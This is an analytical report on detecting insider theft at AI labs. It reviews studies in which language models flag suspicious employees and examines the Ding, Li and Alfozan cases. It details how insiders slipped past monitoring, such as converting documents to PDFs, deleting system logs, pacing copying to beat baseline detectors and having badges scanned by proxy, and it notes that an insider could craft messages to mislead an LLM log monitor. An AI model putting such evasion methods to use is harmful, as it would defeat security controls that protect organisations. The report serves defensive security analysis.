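Language models can read emails, chat messages and login records together, which older software did poorly. OpenAI has already used its models in an insider investigation. The published experiments are less reassuring, and many repeat the weaknesses of earlier studies. *DMFI* (2025) adapts language models to read logs and tests them on releases 4.2 and 5.2. Release 5.2 has 99 insiders among 2,000 employees, about 40 times the share in release 6.2.

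*Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) applied a newer kind of neural network to data from release 6.2, but it used only the people it counted as insiders because the dataset was so large. Since the test left out their thousands of colleagues, it can't show how many innocent people the network would flag.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) describes a small experiment in which the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 385 system-log messages, four of them from insiders. Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found the four, but one of the models wrongly flagged just over 10 percent of the innocent messages, or about ten for every insider message. A test in which a model reads logs it wrote itself is a poor guide to performance, and would be for the much stronger models released since.

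*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports false alarms per day, which few studies do. On release 4.2 of the CERT data, a simple set of rules produced about 80 a day among 1,000 users. Requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alert reduced this to 6.3, with an F1 score of 0.675 for identifying the insiders. Another method produced only 0.4 a day but caught almost no insiders. At the rate of 6.3 per 1,000 users, 4,000 staff would generate about 25 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than one analyst full time. The paper mistakenly describes the CERT data as records from a real company, so its results are weaker evidence about real workplaces than it claims.

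OrgForge-IT tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company with three insiders. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in with that employee's account, so the log shows the victim's name. The better models cleared the victim, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but blamed the wrong person. AI labs increasingly face a similar problem because AI agents work under employees' accounts.

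The same experiment showed a drawback of requiring more evidence. An analyst who acts only when two kinds of record look suspicious will miss a careless employee who leaves a password in shared code, because that shows up in only one kind of record. A company may therefore need different rules for carelessness and theft.

Investigators also need to know why the software flagged someone. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined explanations of language models trained on release 4.2. A result from one run held up in only one of five repeat runs, which used a different random starting point or a different model. An employee who asks why the company is investigating him could get different explanations from two equally good copies of the same software.

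### Advice for nuclear sites

PNNL's 2026 report on nuclear sites considers whether such tools belong in places where mistakes are especially dangerous. PNNL expects AI to monitor continuously, find patterns across several systems and apply the same criteria to everyone. The report also lists risks, including disrupted work, misuse, unfairness, loss of privacy and new opportunities for attackers, and calls for a systematic way to reduce them.

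Consistency is a limited advantage, because software with a poor criterion will flag the same innocent people every time. The warning about attackers applies strongly to AI labs. A monitoring system holds detailed records on every employee, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. If a language model reads the logs, an insider could also write messages designed to mislead it.

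Nuclear sites are probably easier to monitor than AI labs, because more of their work is routine.

### What no experiment has tested

None of these experiments shows how well monitoring works on AI researchers. Google is an AI developer and its researchers were presumably among the staff in Facade's test, but the headline false-positive rates cover the whole company. The CERT data contain no code repositories or training clusters, and PRODIGAL's records date from 2012 to 2014. From these tests, a lab could only guess how often a detector would flag its researchers.

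No public experiment has combined real innocent staff with real insiders. PRODIGAL had real employees and scripted thieves. In *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025), people with technical backgrounds acted out attacks during a 30-day exercise, while a program simulated the innocent activity. Both approaches are useful, but someone playing a thief has no career to lose and may take risks that a real thief would avoid.

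The largest gap concerns insiders who know they are being monitored. One of PRODIGAL's planted plots involved staff evading SureView, and the combined ranking scored 0.98 on it. That result is encouraging, but the red team designed its plots without considering how the detectors worked. An insider at an AI lab may have read these papers. If he knows that the software compares him with his own past behavior, he can copy slightly more each week until a large transfer looks ordinary. PRODIGAL's plots lasted at most a month, so they could not test such a slow theft.

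A lab could run this experiment on itself by giving a red team of its own researchers the detection rules and several months to try to remove a dummy set of model weights. The lab should record whether its analysts caught the red team and how many innocent employees the analysts investigated during the test.

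## Copied files at Google and xAI

The thefts that PRODIGAL's red team planted lasted a month at most. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for almost a year while the company logged his network activity. Google discovered the copying nearly eight months after he had stopped. Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, copied files on a single day and resigned three days later, according to the company's lawsuit against him. Court papers from the two cases give dates for the copying and much of what followed, dates that companies rarely publish.

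Those papers come mostly from people with a reason to make the controls sound thorough. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors and employers list every measure they can. Their lists are useful for identifying which controls existed, but they are weak evidence of how well those controls worked.

### What Google was logging

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes a data-loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of Google's network. Google also logged employees' activity, including files sent to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It collected badge times, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in one database, which software and human analysts checked regularly.

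If these records showed an employee's account logging in from one place while his badge opened a door in another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Staff had to report remote work from abroad, and Google automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. These limits depend on a person's location, not his nationality, though in practice they mostly inconvenience staff with family in those countries.

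Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, work efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it. The indictment doesn't mention Facade, Google's insider detector, but Facade would be most likely to miss the kind of insider who copies documents from his own field of engineering.

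### Ding's timeline

Prosecutors gave these dates in the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| 13 June 2022 | He begins receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He is in China, where he joins Rongshu's investor meetings from about December |
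| 2 May 2023 | He makes his last upload to the first account |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and is its chief executive |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge at his Google building while he is in China |
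| 8 December 2023 | He explains the latest upload to a Google investigator and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns, giving 5 January as his last day |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

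Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 renminbi a month, about $14,800 at the time, plus a bonus and shares. Ding did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement barred him from outside work directly related to Google's business. Enforcing such a rule depends heavily on employees disclosing their outside work, which those who intend to break the rule won't do.

### How the files got past the monitoring

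On his Google laptop, Ding copied the contents of the original documents into Apple Notes, converted the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to his personal account. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him "evade immediate detection". At the trial they told the jury that he had bypassed Google's internal monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

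Prosecutors did not say which rule should have caught the PDFs, or whether a rule raised an alert that nobody followed up, so the case shows that repackaging the files helped but not why.

Google had records of the uploads. When its investigators searched Ding's network history on 29 December 2023, they found transfers that had begun 19 months earlier. As in Teixeira's case, the logs were good enough to reconstruct the copying once someone had a reason to check them.

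Press reports of how much he took range from 500 files to 14,000. The Department of Justice put the number at more than 500 files when it announced the first indictment in March 2024, and the February 2025 indictment raised it to more than 1,000. The government later counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government probably confused pages with files when it reported 14,000 files. Prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

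The 1,255 documents uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023 average fewer than four a day, a number a researcher could easily save for innocent reasons. The actual uploads were less even, and Bloomberg Government described two batches of trade-secret documents. Still, a detector that looks for unusual quantities, as PRODIGAL did, could miss copying at that average pace. The destination was more unusual, since every file went to a personal account. A rule based on where files go works the same way however an employee repackages them, but it will also flag everyone who sends a payslip home.

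### The interview on 8 December

Google had a good chance to discover the whole theft three weeks before it did. It detected the 2 December upload within six days, and an investigator questioned Ding. Ding said that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and that he did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that included the words "I have permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies of such information".

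His explanation was plausible, because engineers keep records of their work for performance reviews and job applications. Most people who give an investigator this answer are probably telling the truth. According to The Wire China, his lawyers later made a similar argument about the earlier files, calling them personal notes that helped him remember what he had learned at Google.

The investigators could have checked his answer against his network history. When they searched it on 29 December, they found the earlier uploads. If they had searched it on or before 8 December, they would have found more than 1,000 files in another personal account, which is hard to explain as evidence for a performance review. An innocent employee need never have known about the search. A log search is a much better second test than an interview, because the person under suspicion can't influence the result.

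The delay mattered because Ding still had the files. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, published after the verdict, reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement. The files went from one personal system to another, so the monitoring on his work laptop could not detect the transfer.

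On the day of the interview, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government identified the colleague as a former intern of Ding's. Prosecutors did not say whether the investigator knew where Ding was, or whether the scans produced an Impossible Location Signal. A signal would also have required a login to his account from abroad. Google's cameras had filmed the colleague at the entrance, but investigators had no reason to watch the footage until they learned about the pitch.

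That pitch exposed Ding when Google heard about it 35 days later, though the indictment does not explain how Google found out. He gave it outside the company, where no employee monitoring would have detected it. Ding had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An insider who wants to profit from stolen knowledge often has to advertise that he has it. A company can watch for this by searching conference programmes and records of new companies for the names of staff with access to its most valuable secrets, although this will also turn up many harmless side projects.

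### What the logs could not prove

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

His lawyers had argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them and Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. One item marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. Prosecutors maintained that only staff whose jobs related to the secrets could see them. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but a company that lets most staff read most files makes theft harder to detect and gives a thief's lawyers a defence.

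Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions in June 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Chhabria set aside the seven espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

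The espionage counts failed because the government's evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state dated from after the thefts it had charged, which took place between June 2022 and April 2023. Logs can show precisely when files were copied, but not whom the thief meant to benefit. The evidence of intent included a November 2023 presentation that cited Chinese policy and a December 2023 application to a Shanghai talent programme. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that the December download continued the same crime, but Chhabria said they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

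On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, while the probation office had suggested no more than six months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and Soha both put the fine at $2,500, while Mint puts it at $25,000. Miller and Mint both report that he must also pay about $190,000 in restitution.

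Ding is appealing his conviction. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was defunct and that he could face removal from the United States.

Chhabria's August order called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The August description is more worrying for Google's security team, because it would mean that a feeble theft went undiscovered for 19 months.

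### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, xAI's main model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all the company's technology.

In June and July 2025, xAI helped Li sell shares worth about $7 million. He received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential information and trade secrets from his work laptop to a personal device or online account. The company accuses him of renaming and compressing the files before uploading them, then deleting his browser history and system logs. It described the material as "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

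Li resigned on 28 July after accepting a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them. xAI says he later admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings, each time with his lawyer present, and also admitted trying to hide it. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reports, dates an admission to 14 August. If that date is right, xAI took at most 20 days to discover the copying. xAI sued on 28 August.

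xAI listed its security measures in the complaint. They included background checks, regular training, encrypted laptops, an outside security audit and a baseline drawn from NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information held by contractors. These are respectable measures, but none of them stops an authorised engineer from uploading a file. A background check on Li would have found a Stanford doctorate and a list of publications.

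On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) gave him three business days to surrender the personal devices and online accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, with their passwords, for up to 14 days of forensic examination. He could buy new devices. The order also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and from discussing generative AI with those companies' staff.

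Lin also set a deadline for Li to say which parts of these demands, if any, he would refuse under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Theft of trade secrets can be a crime as well as a civil wrong, so answering an employer's questions can expose an accused engineer to prosecution. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless Lin or the parties extended it.

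Later that September, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) names Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, among those xAI said OpenAI had targeted. According to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 without leave to amend because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A company's logs may show that a file left, but they don't record what happened at the competitor.

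### Why people copy before they resign

An engineer who plans to stay has little use for a private copy of his employer's files, because he can open them at work. Once he accepts a new job, he may want the files elsewhere, and he knows roughly when he will lose access. He may also expect the company to examine his account after he gives notice, which is a reason to copy the files before resigning.

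Li's alleged copying fits this pattern closely. Ding's fits only if it is measured from his decision to leave. He started uploading files 584 days before he resigned, but only 23 days before the emails about the job at Rongshu. He evidently began planning his next career long before he told anyone at Google. The risk begins when an employee starts looking for another job, before the employer sees a resignation letter.

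Chhabria found that Ding meant to enrich himself and his company, and Li was moving to an American rival, so neither case fits the usual picture of a foreign service recruiting a spy. Both men are Chinese nationals, a fact that xAI put in the fourth paragraph of its complaint, but an engineer of any nationality could have the motives on record. Vetting that concentrates on foreign ties would do little to find people who simply want a better job.

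### California's ban on non-compete clauses

In places that enforce non-compete clauses, an employer can keep a departing researcher from joining a rival for months, while what he knows loses value. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, voids almost all such clauses. A state appeals court held in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) that an employer can't block someone's new job by arguing that he will inevitably use the trade secrets he knows. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued Li, forbids judges from restricting a person's employment merely because of what he knows.

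An employer in California therefore needs evidence that the employee took something or threatens to misuse it, and logs are the most obvious source. Once xAI had evidence of copying, it obtained an order that temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at any competitor, which no contract could have done. California's ban on noncompete agreements protects workers' freedom to change jobs, but it also gives companies a strong reason to monitor them and keep the records for years.

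These lawsuits can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Under the order, xAI decided when the deletion was complete, so Li's ability to work in his field depended partly on the company suing him. A judge had reviewed the evidence in Li's case, and xAI said he had admitted copying. But an employer might seek a similar order over ambiguous logs, such as records of an engineer copying his own notes or of an automatic backup, and a researcher could lose a job offer while experts examined his phone. As companies hire from each other more often, disputes over recruits' files, like the one between Apple and OpenAI, will give them more reasons to search former employees' records.

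### What access cuts and exit reviews can do

Companies often cut an employee's access when he gives notice, but that would not have protected any of the files that Ding and Li are known to have taken. Li had allegedly finished copying three days before he resigned, and Ding's last known upload was 24 days before his own resignation. Cutting access on the day of resignation mainly stops people who copy afterwards, and it may lead others to copy earlier. Cutting access to model weights that day is still sensible, since a departing employee rarely needs them to hand over his work. Removing all access at once makes a handover harder and can insult an employee who has done nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers have shown how a rude exit can turn into a grievance.

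An exit review searches a departing employee's past activity and can find copying that has already happened. How far back it should go depends on the kind of insider the company wants to catch. A 90-day review on the day Li resigned would have covered the alleged copying. The same review of Ding would have covered the December upload, which Google already knew about, but not the 1,255 earlier documents. It would have had to go back 238 days to reach the last of those documents and more than a year and a half to reach the first. A search limited to transfers to outside accounts can cover two years without showing the investigator much about the person's ordinary work.

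A test for insiders is more precise when applied to departing employees if insiders are more common among them. Suppose that 400 of the lab's 4,000 employees leave each year, and that two of its four insiders are among them. One leaver in 200 would then be an insider, compared with one employee in 1,000. A test that catches 90 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag an average of 1.8 insiders and about 4 innocent people among the leavers. About 31 percent of the people flagged would be insiders, compared with 8 percent if the whole staff were tested. Reviewing all 400 leavers at two hours each would take about half of one analyst's working year.

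Those numbers are invented, and the advantage is fragile because honest leavers copy files too. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary staff may flag a much larger share of honest leavers. If it flags 5 percent of them, precision falls back to 8 percent. A company can reduce these false alarms by giving leavers an approved way to take personal files, with a colleague checking what goes out. Using a personal cloud account instead would then be more suspicious.

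Exit documents are a much weaker means of detection. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything but, according to prosecutors, still had more than 1,000 files. Li signed xAI's certificate a week after the alleged copying. A signature can deter some people and remind forgetful ones to check their laptops, and it helps the company in court. xAI's claims against Li include breach of the certificate. xAI's agreement also lets it inspect a departing employee's personal system to verify the deletion, but an employer can't reasonably do that to everyone who resigns.

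### Signals that nobody acted on

The time from copying to discovery differed enormously.

| Copying | First copied | Company knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, first account | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 587 days |
| Ding, second account | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | At most 6 days |
| Li | 25 July 2025 | By 14 August 2025 | At most 20 days |

Even the shortest delay in discovery was too long to stop the files from leaving, but early discovery can still limit how people use them. If Li admitted the copying on 14 August, xAI knew about it five days before he was due to start at OpenAI and could go to court before a competitor had much chance to benefit. Early discovery helps in this way with code and design documents, which take time to exploit, but a thief can run copied model weights the same day.

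Some of the signals were weak on their own. xAI knew that Li had sold about $7 million in shares because it had arranged the sales, but treating that as suspicious would mean suspecting everyone who sells shares in a successful start-up. Ding's five months in China were equally weak evidence, because many innocent engineers make long visits to their families.

Other signals were much more informative. Deleting system logs from a work laptop has few innocent explanations, and a company can detect it if the laptop continually sends copies of its logs to a central store that the employee can't alter. Google's records of Ding's uploads could have led investigators to the theft at any time after May 2022. Prosecutors did not say how many other employees had similar uploads in their records, so it's impossible to tell how many innocent people Google would have had to question to find him.

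Ding asked his former intern to scan his badge periodically while he was travelling, so that he would seem to be at work. No log recorded the request, and the intern told Google about it only when investigators asked, after they had watched the footage. A junior employee may find it hard to refuse such a favour or to report a former boss, and may see it as covering for a colleague on holiday. Companies can teach staff never to use another person's badge, and promise not to punish those who report being asked to. This rule would produce few false alarms, because honest employees have little reason to make such a request.

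## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden microphone behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer whom the company had hired in July 2025. No court has yet tested the allegations against him. Copying files, as Ding and Li did, leaves a record on the company's systems, but a hidden microphone may not.

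### The charge and the hearings

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

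When announcing the arrest, officials went beyond the charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the case to the "global super intelligence race", and Kash Patel, the FBI's director, spoke of counterintelligence. In October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

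On 19 October Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview on 6 November.

In mid-November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government on Alfozan's part, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November, after Alfozan had spent more than six weeks in custody, Judge Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan's trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

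At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because theft of trade secrets requires proof that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner. His lawyers deny that he was working for Saudi Arabia and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Prosecutors say their investigation is unfinished.

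### The evidence by date

Most of the evidence comes from the criminal complaint, which became public on 13 October, and from prosecutors' later filings opposing bail. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* dates the accused employee's searches in an internal AI tool, and Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* dates the chatbot prompts.

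| Date in 2026 | Allegation | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks about meeting rooms, their calendars and where outside partners meet | Records of the internal AI tool |
| September | He looks for details of a Saudi ministry's visit on 9 September | Records of the internal AI tool |
| September | He appears near the executive conference room at least eight times | Office cameras |
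| September | He records dozens of meetings over three weeks | Audio files on his personal computer |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone asks how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder | A chatbot account associated with his wife |
| About 28 September | He plants the device | OpenAI's investigation |
| 30 September | Security staff find the device | A sweep of the room |
| 5 October | He returns and looks behind the television | A camera added after the discovery |
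| 5 October | He leaves a bag with a second recorder in another room | Security staff who opened the bag |

The dates are hard to reconcile. If Alfozan planted the device on 28 September, it could have recorded for about two days, or 48 hours, before security staff found it. But prosecutors say the recordings of OpenAI meetings run throughout September. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, puts the audio on his laptop at more than 160 hours and attributes it to the device in the conference room.

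He may have used another recorder, or planted the same one earlier. Prosecutors counted 540 recordings on one of his devices and said dozens were of OpenAI meetings, so many of the files may be unrelated to the company. But if the dates are right, someone had been recording OpenAI's meetings for about three weeks before the company noticed.

The audio files came to light only after the arrest. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's encrypted memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Alfozan uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe them. If he used his own computer and a home connection, OpenAI's data-loss prevention software would have had nothing to inspect.

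### How OpenAI found the device

Neither OpenAI nor prosecutors have mentioned a monitoring alert before the sweep, which Antena 3 describes as a routine check. Security staff found a thumb-size circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port, which can power it for as long as it stays plugged in. OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", citing its encryption and audio monitoring, but the hardware was a hobbyist's board that sells for $24 on Amazon.

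Physical sweeps avoid much of the false-alarm problem of behaviour analytics, because a microphone wrapped in toilet paper has hardly any innocent explanations. They also barely intrude on innocent employees' privacy, since security staff search a room and not a person's records. However, a sweep does not identify the device's owner.

How much a recorder captures depends on how often staff sweep rooms for devices. If they search a room every seven days, a device planted on a random day will run for an average of three and a half days before it is found, even if the searches never miss a device. OpenAI has not published its schedule. A sweep also misses a phone in the pocket of someone invited to the meeting, and it can miss a recorder that its owner collects each evening to copy the files.

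The conference room had no camera in September. OpenAI then installed one, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The camera was useful because the company knew where to point it and whoever had planted the device had a reason to come back. Permanent cameras in every meeting room would be harder to justify, because they would film thousands of legitimate meetings, and anyone who broke into the camera system could watch the executives it was meant to protect.

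### What pointed to Alfozan

The corridor footage is weak evidence by itself, because engineers walk past many rooms they aren't authorized to use. The Associated Press counted nearly a dozen occasions in September when he was near the room, and Kikar HaShabbat counted eight. The searches for rooms and calendars are also ambiguous.

Once OpenAI had the device and an approximate date, weak records became much more useful, because the company no longer had to ask whether there was an insider. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of a lab's 4,000 staff passed the room in the two days before the sweep, and that 40 staff had recently asked the AI tool about executive rooms. If the two groups were unrelated, about two innocent people would be in both. Executive assistants would be in both because of their jobs, which an investigator could check without interviewing them. Records that could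 not have raised a useful alarm in August could therefore help narrow a list of suspects in October.

The chatbot prompts are stronger evidence. They covered continuous recording, Wi-Fi and memory card encryption, which a hobbyist might ask about, but according to Tom's Guide, some also mentioned the MAC address of the device OpenAI had found. A MAC address identifies a specific piece of network hardware, so the prompts point to that particular board, not just an interest in recorders. Prosecutors associate the account with Alfozan's wife, so the prompts don't prove who typed them.

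The bag was the most direct evidence. Security staff opened it on 5 October and found Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a recorder similar to the first. After his arrest, investigators reported that his phone held photographs of another recording device and of television panels elsewhere in OpenAI's offices, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Prosecutors regard the photographs as possible preparation for planting more devices.

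### OpenAI's claim about its models

On 13 October OpenAI said it had used its own models to "understand the device and where it had come from", and so identified the employee who had planted it. If the models themselves identified the employee, this would be the first public case of a language model identifying an insider at an AI lab. The published experiments cannot show this because they use simulated logs.

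The company has not said which models it used, what records they processed or what results they produced. Its statement is consistent with a model having only recognised the circuit board from a photograph and explained its software to an investigator, or with a model having searched staff records and produced a name. As Tom's Guide points out, OpenAI has not claimed that AI identified the suspect without help.

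Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the main investigative work and the company saw a chance for marketing. Pilton was outside the investigation, so his view is an informed guess. But the evidence prosecutors have described (footage, queries, prompts and a bag containing an identity card) would persuade a court without AI analysis.

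The date on which a model first named Alfozan would help show whether it gave investigators a lead. If the model did so before 5 October, investigators then confirmed the lead with the camera and the bag, but after that date they already had the name from the identity card. OpenAI would also have to disclose how many other employees the model had suggested, because a list of 30 names that includes the right one is much less impressive than a single name.

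Prosecutors have not named the chatbot that received the prompts. If it was ChatGPT, the most specific evidence was on OpenAI's servers, and Pilton suggests the company could easily have read it, depending on the account's settings. There is no public evidence that OpenAI searched a customer's conversations before going to the FBI. Other employers could not search those conversations themselves and would depend on police obtaining a warrant. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what Forbes had described as the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data, in a child-exploitation case. An AI company that investigates its own staff therefore needs a rule about when its security team may open customer accounts, including those of employees' families.

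### Questions to the company's AI assistant

The August and September searches went through a tool that OpenAI staff use for work, which Antena 3 identifies as Codex. Alfozan allegedly asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and requested a list of the day's meetings in a particular room. According to Reuters' November story, carried by NDTV, he also looked for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Antena 3 also reports questions about Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and a request for internal context, such as Slack messages, on the ministry's visit.

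Older activity logs record that someone opened a calendar or a document, and an investigator has to guess why. When people question an AI assistant, they state what they want in their own words, often narrowing it down with follow-up questions. They can do this while still planning, before any harm occurs. A dated question could supply the early evidence of intent that prosecutors lacked against Ding, or show that the intent wasn't there.

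An insider also has trouble keeping such questions off the company's systems. If Alfozan did what prosecutors allege, he kept the technical questions about recorders out of the work tool, but he could not do the same with questions about rooms and visitors, because an outside chatbot has no access to OpenAI's calendars. He could have opened the calendars one by one instead, which would have taken longer but left a less explicit record.

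Even so, the questions would probably not have stood out at the time. If a lab's 4,000 staff each asked an assistant 20 questions a day, they would ask about 1.8 million over the 22 working days from 17 August to 16 September. If only one in 1,000 concerned rooms or calendars, a rule that flagged the subject would produce 80 alerts a day, mostly from people looking for a meeting room. A rule that flagged only repeated questions about one restricted room from someone who cannot book it might produce a manageable number, but someone would have had to think of that rule before the device was found.

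Alfozan's questions about Saudi Arabia look more suspicious in hindsight, but they would be a worse basis for a rule. Antena 3 reports that he was the company's only Saudi employee and hosted a round table in September that the Saudi communications minister attended. Prosecutors say he was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. An ambitious engineer with those contacts might ask about his employer's dealings with his home country without planning to record anything. A rule that flagged interest in Saudi Arabia would mostly have detected his national origin. The Los Angeles Times reports that he is listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. Asking about that role would have been fairer, because an employer can ask staff of every nationality to declare outside positions.

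A control on the assistant might have worked better than an alert. There is little reason for the assistant to list a room's meetings for an engineer who has no authority to attend them. Applying the calendars' permissions to its answers would not accuse anybody, but it may not be enough, because companies often leave calendars open to all staff, and an assistant can assemble scattered details that nobody would have gathered by hand.

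Reading everyone's questions would also expose much that has nothing to do with security. Employees may ask an assistant how to word a complaint about a manager, whether an illness entitles them to leave, or what the law says about reporting misconduct. If they believe that security staff routinely read these questions, they will ask them elsewhere, perhaps sharing confidential work there too. Keeping the records closed until there is a specific event to investigate, such as the discovery of a device behind a television, would preserve most of their value as evidence.

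### The staff warnings

According to the Reuters story, the discovery did not surprise a number of former employees. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because access to the shared code repository was wide.

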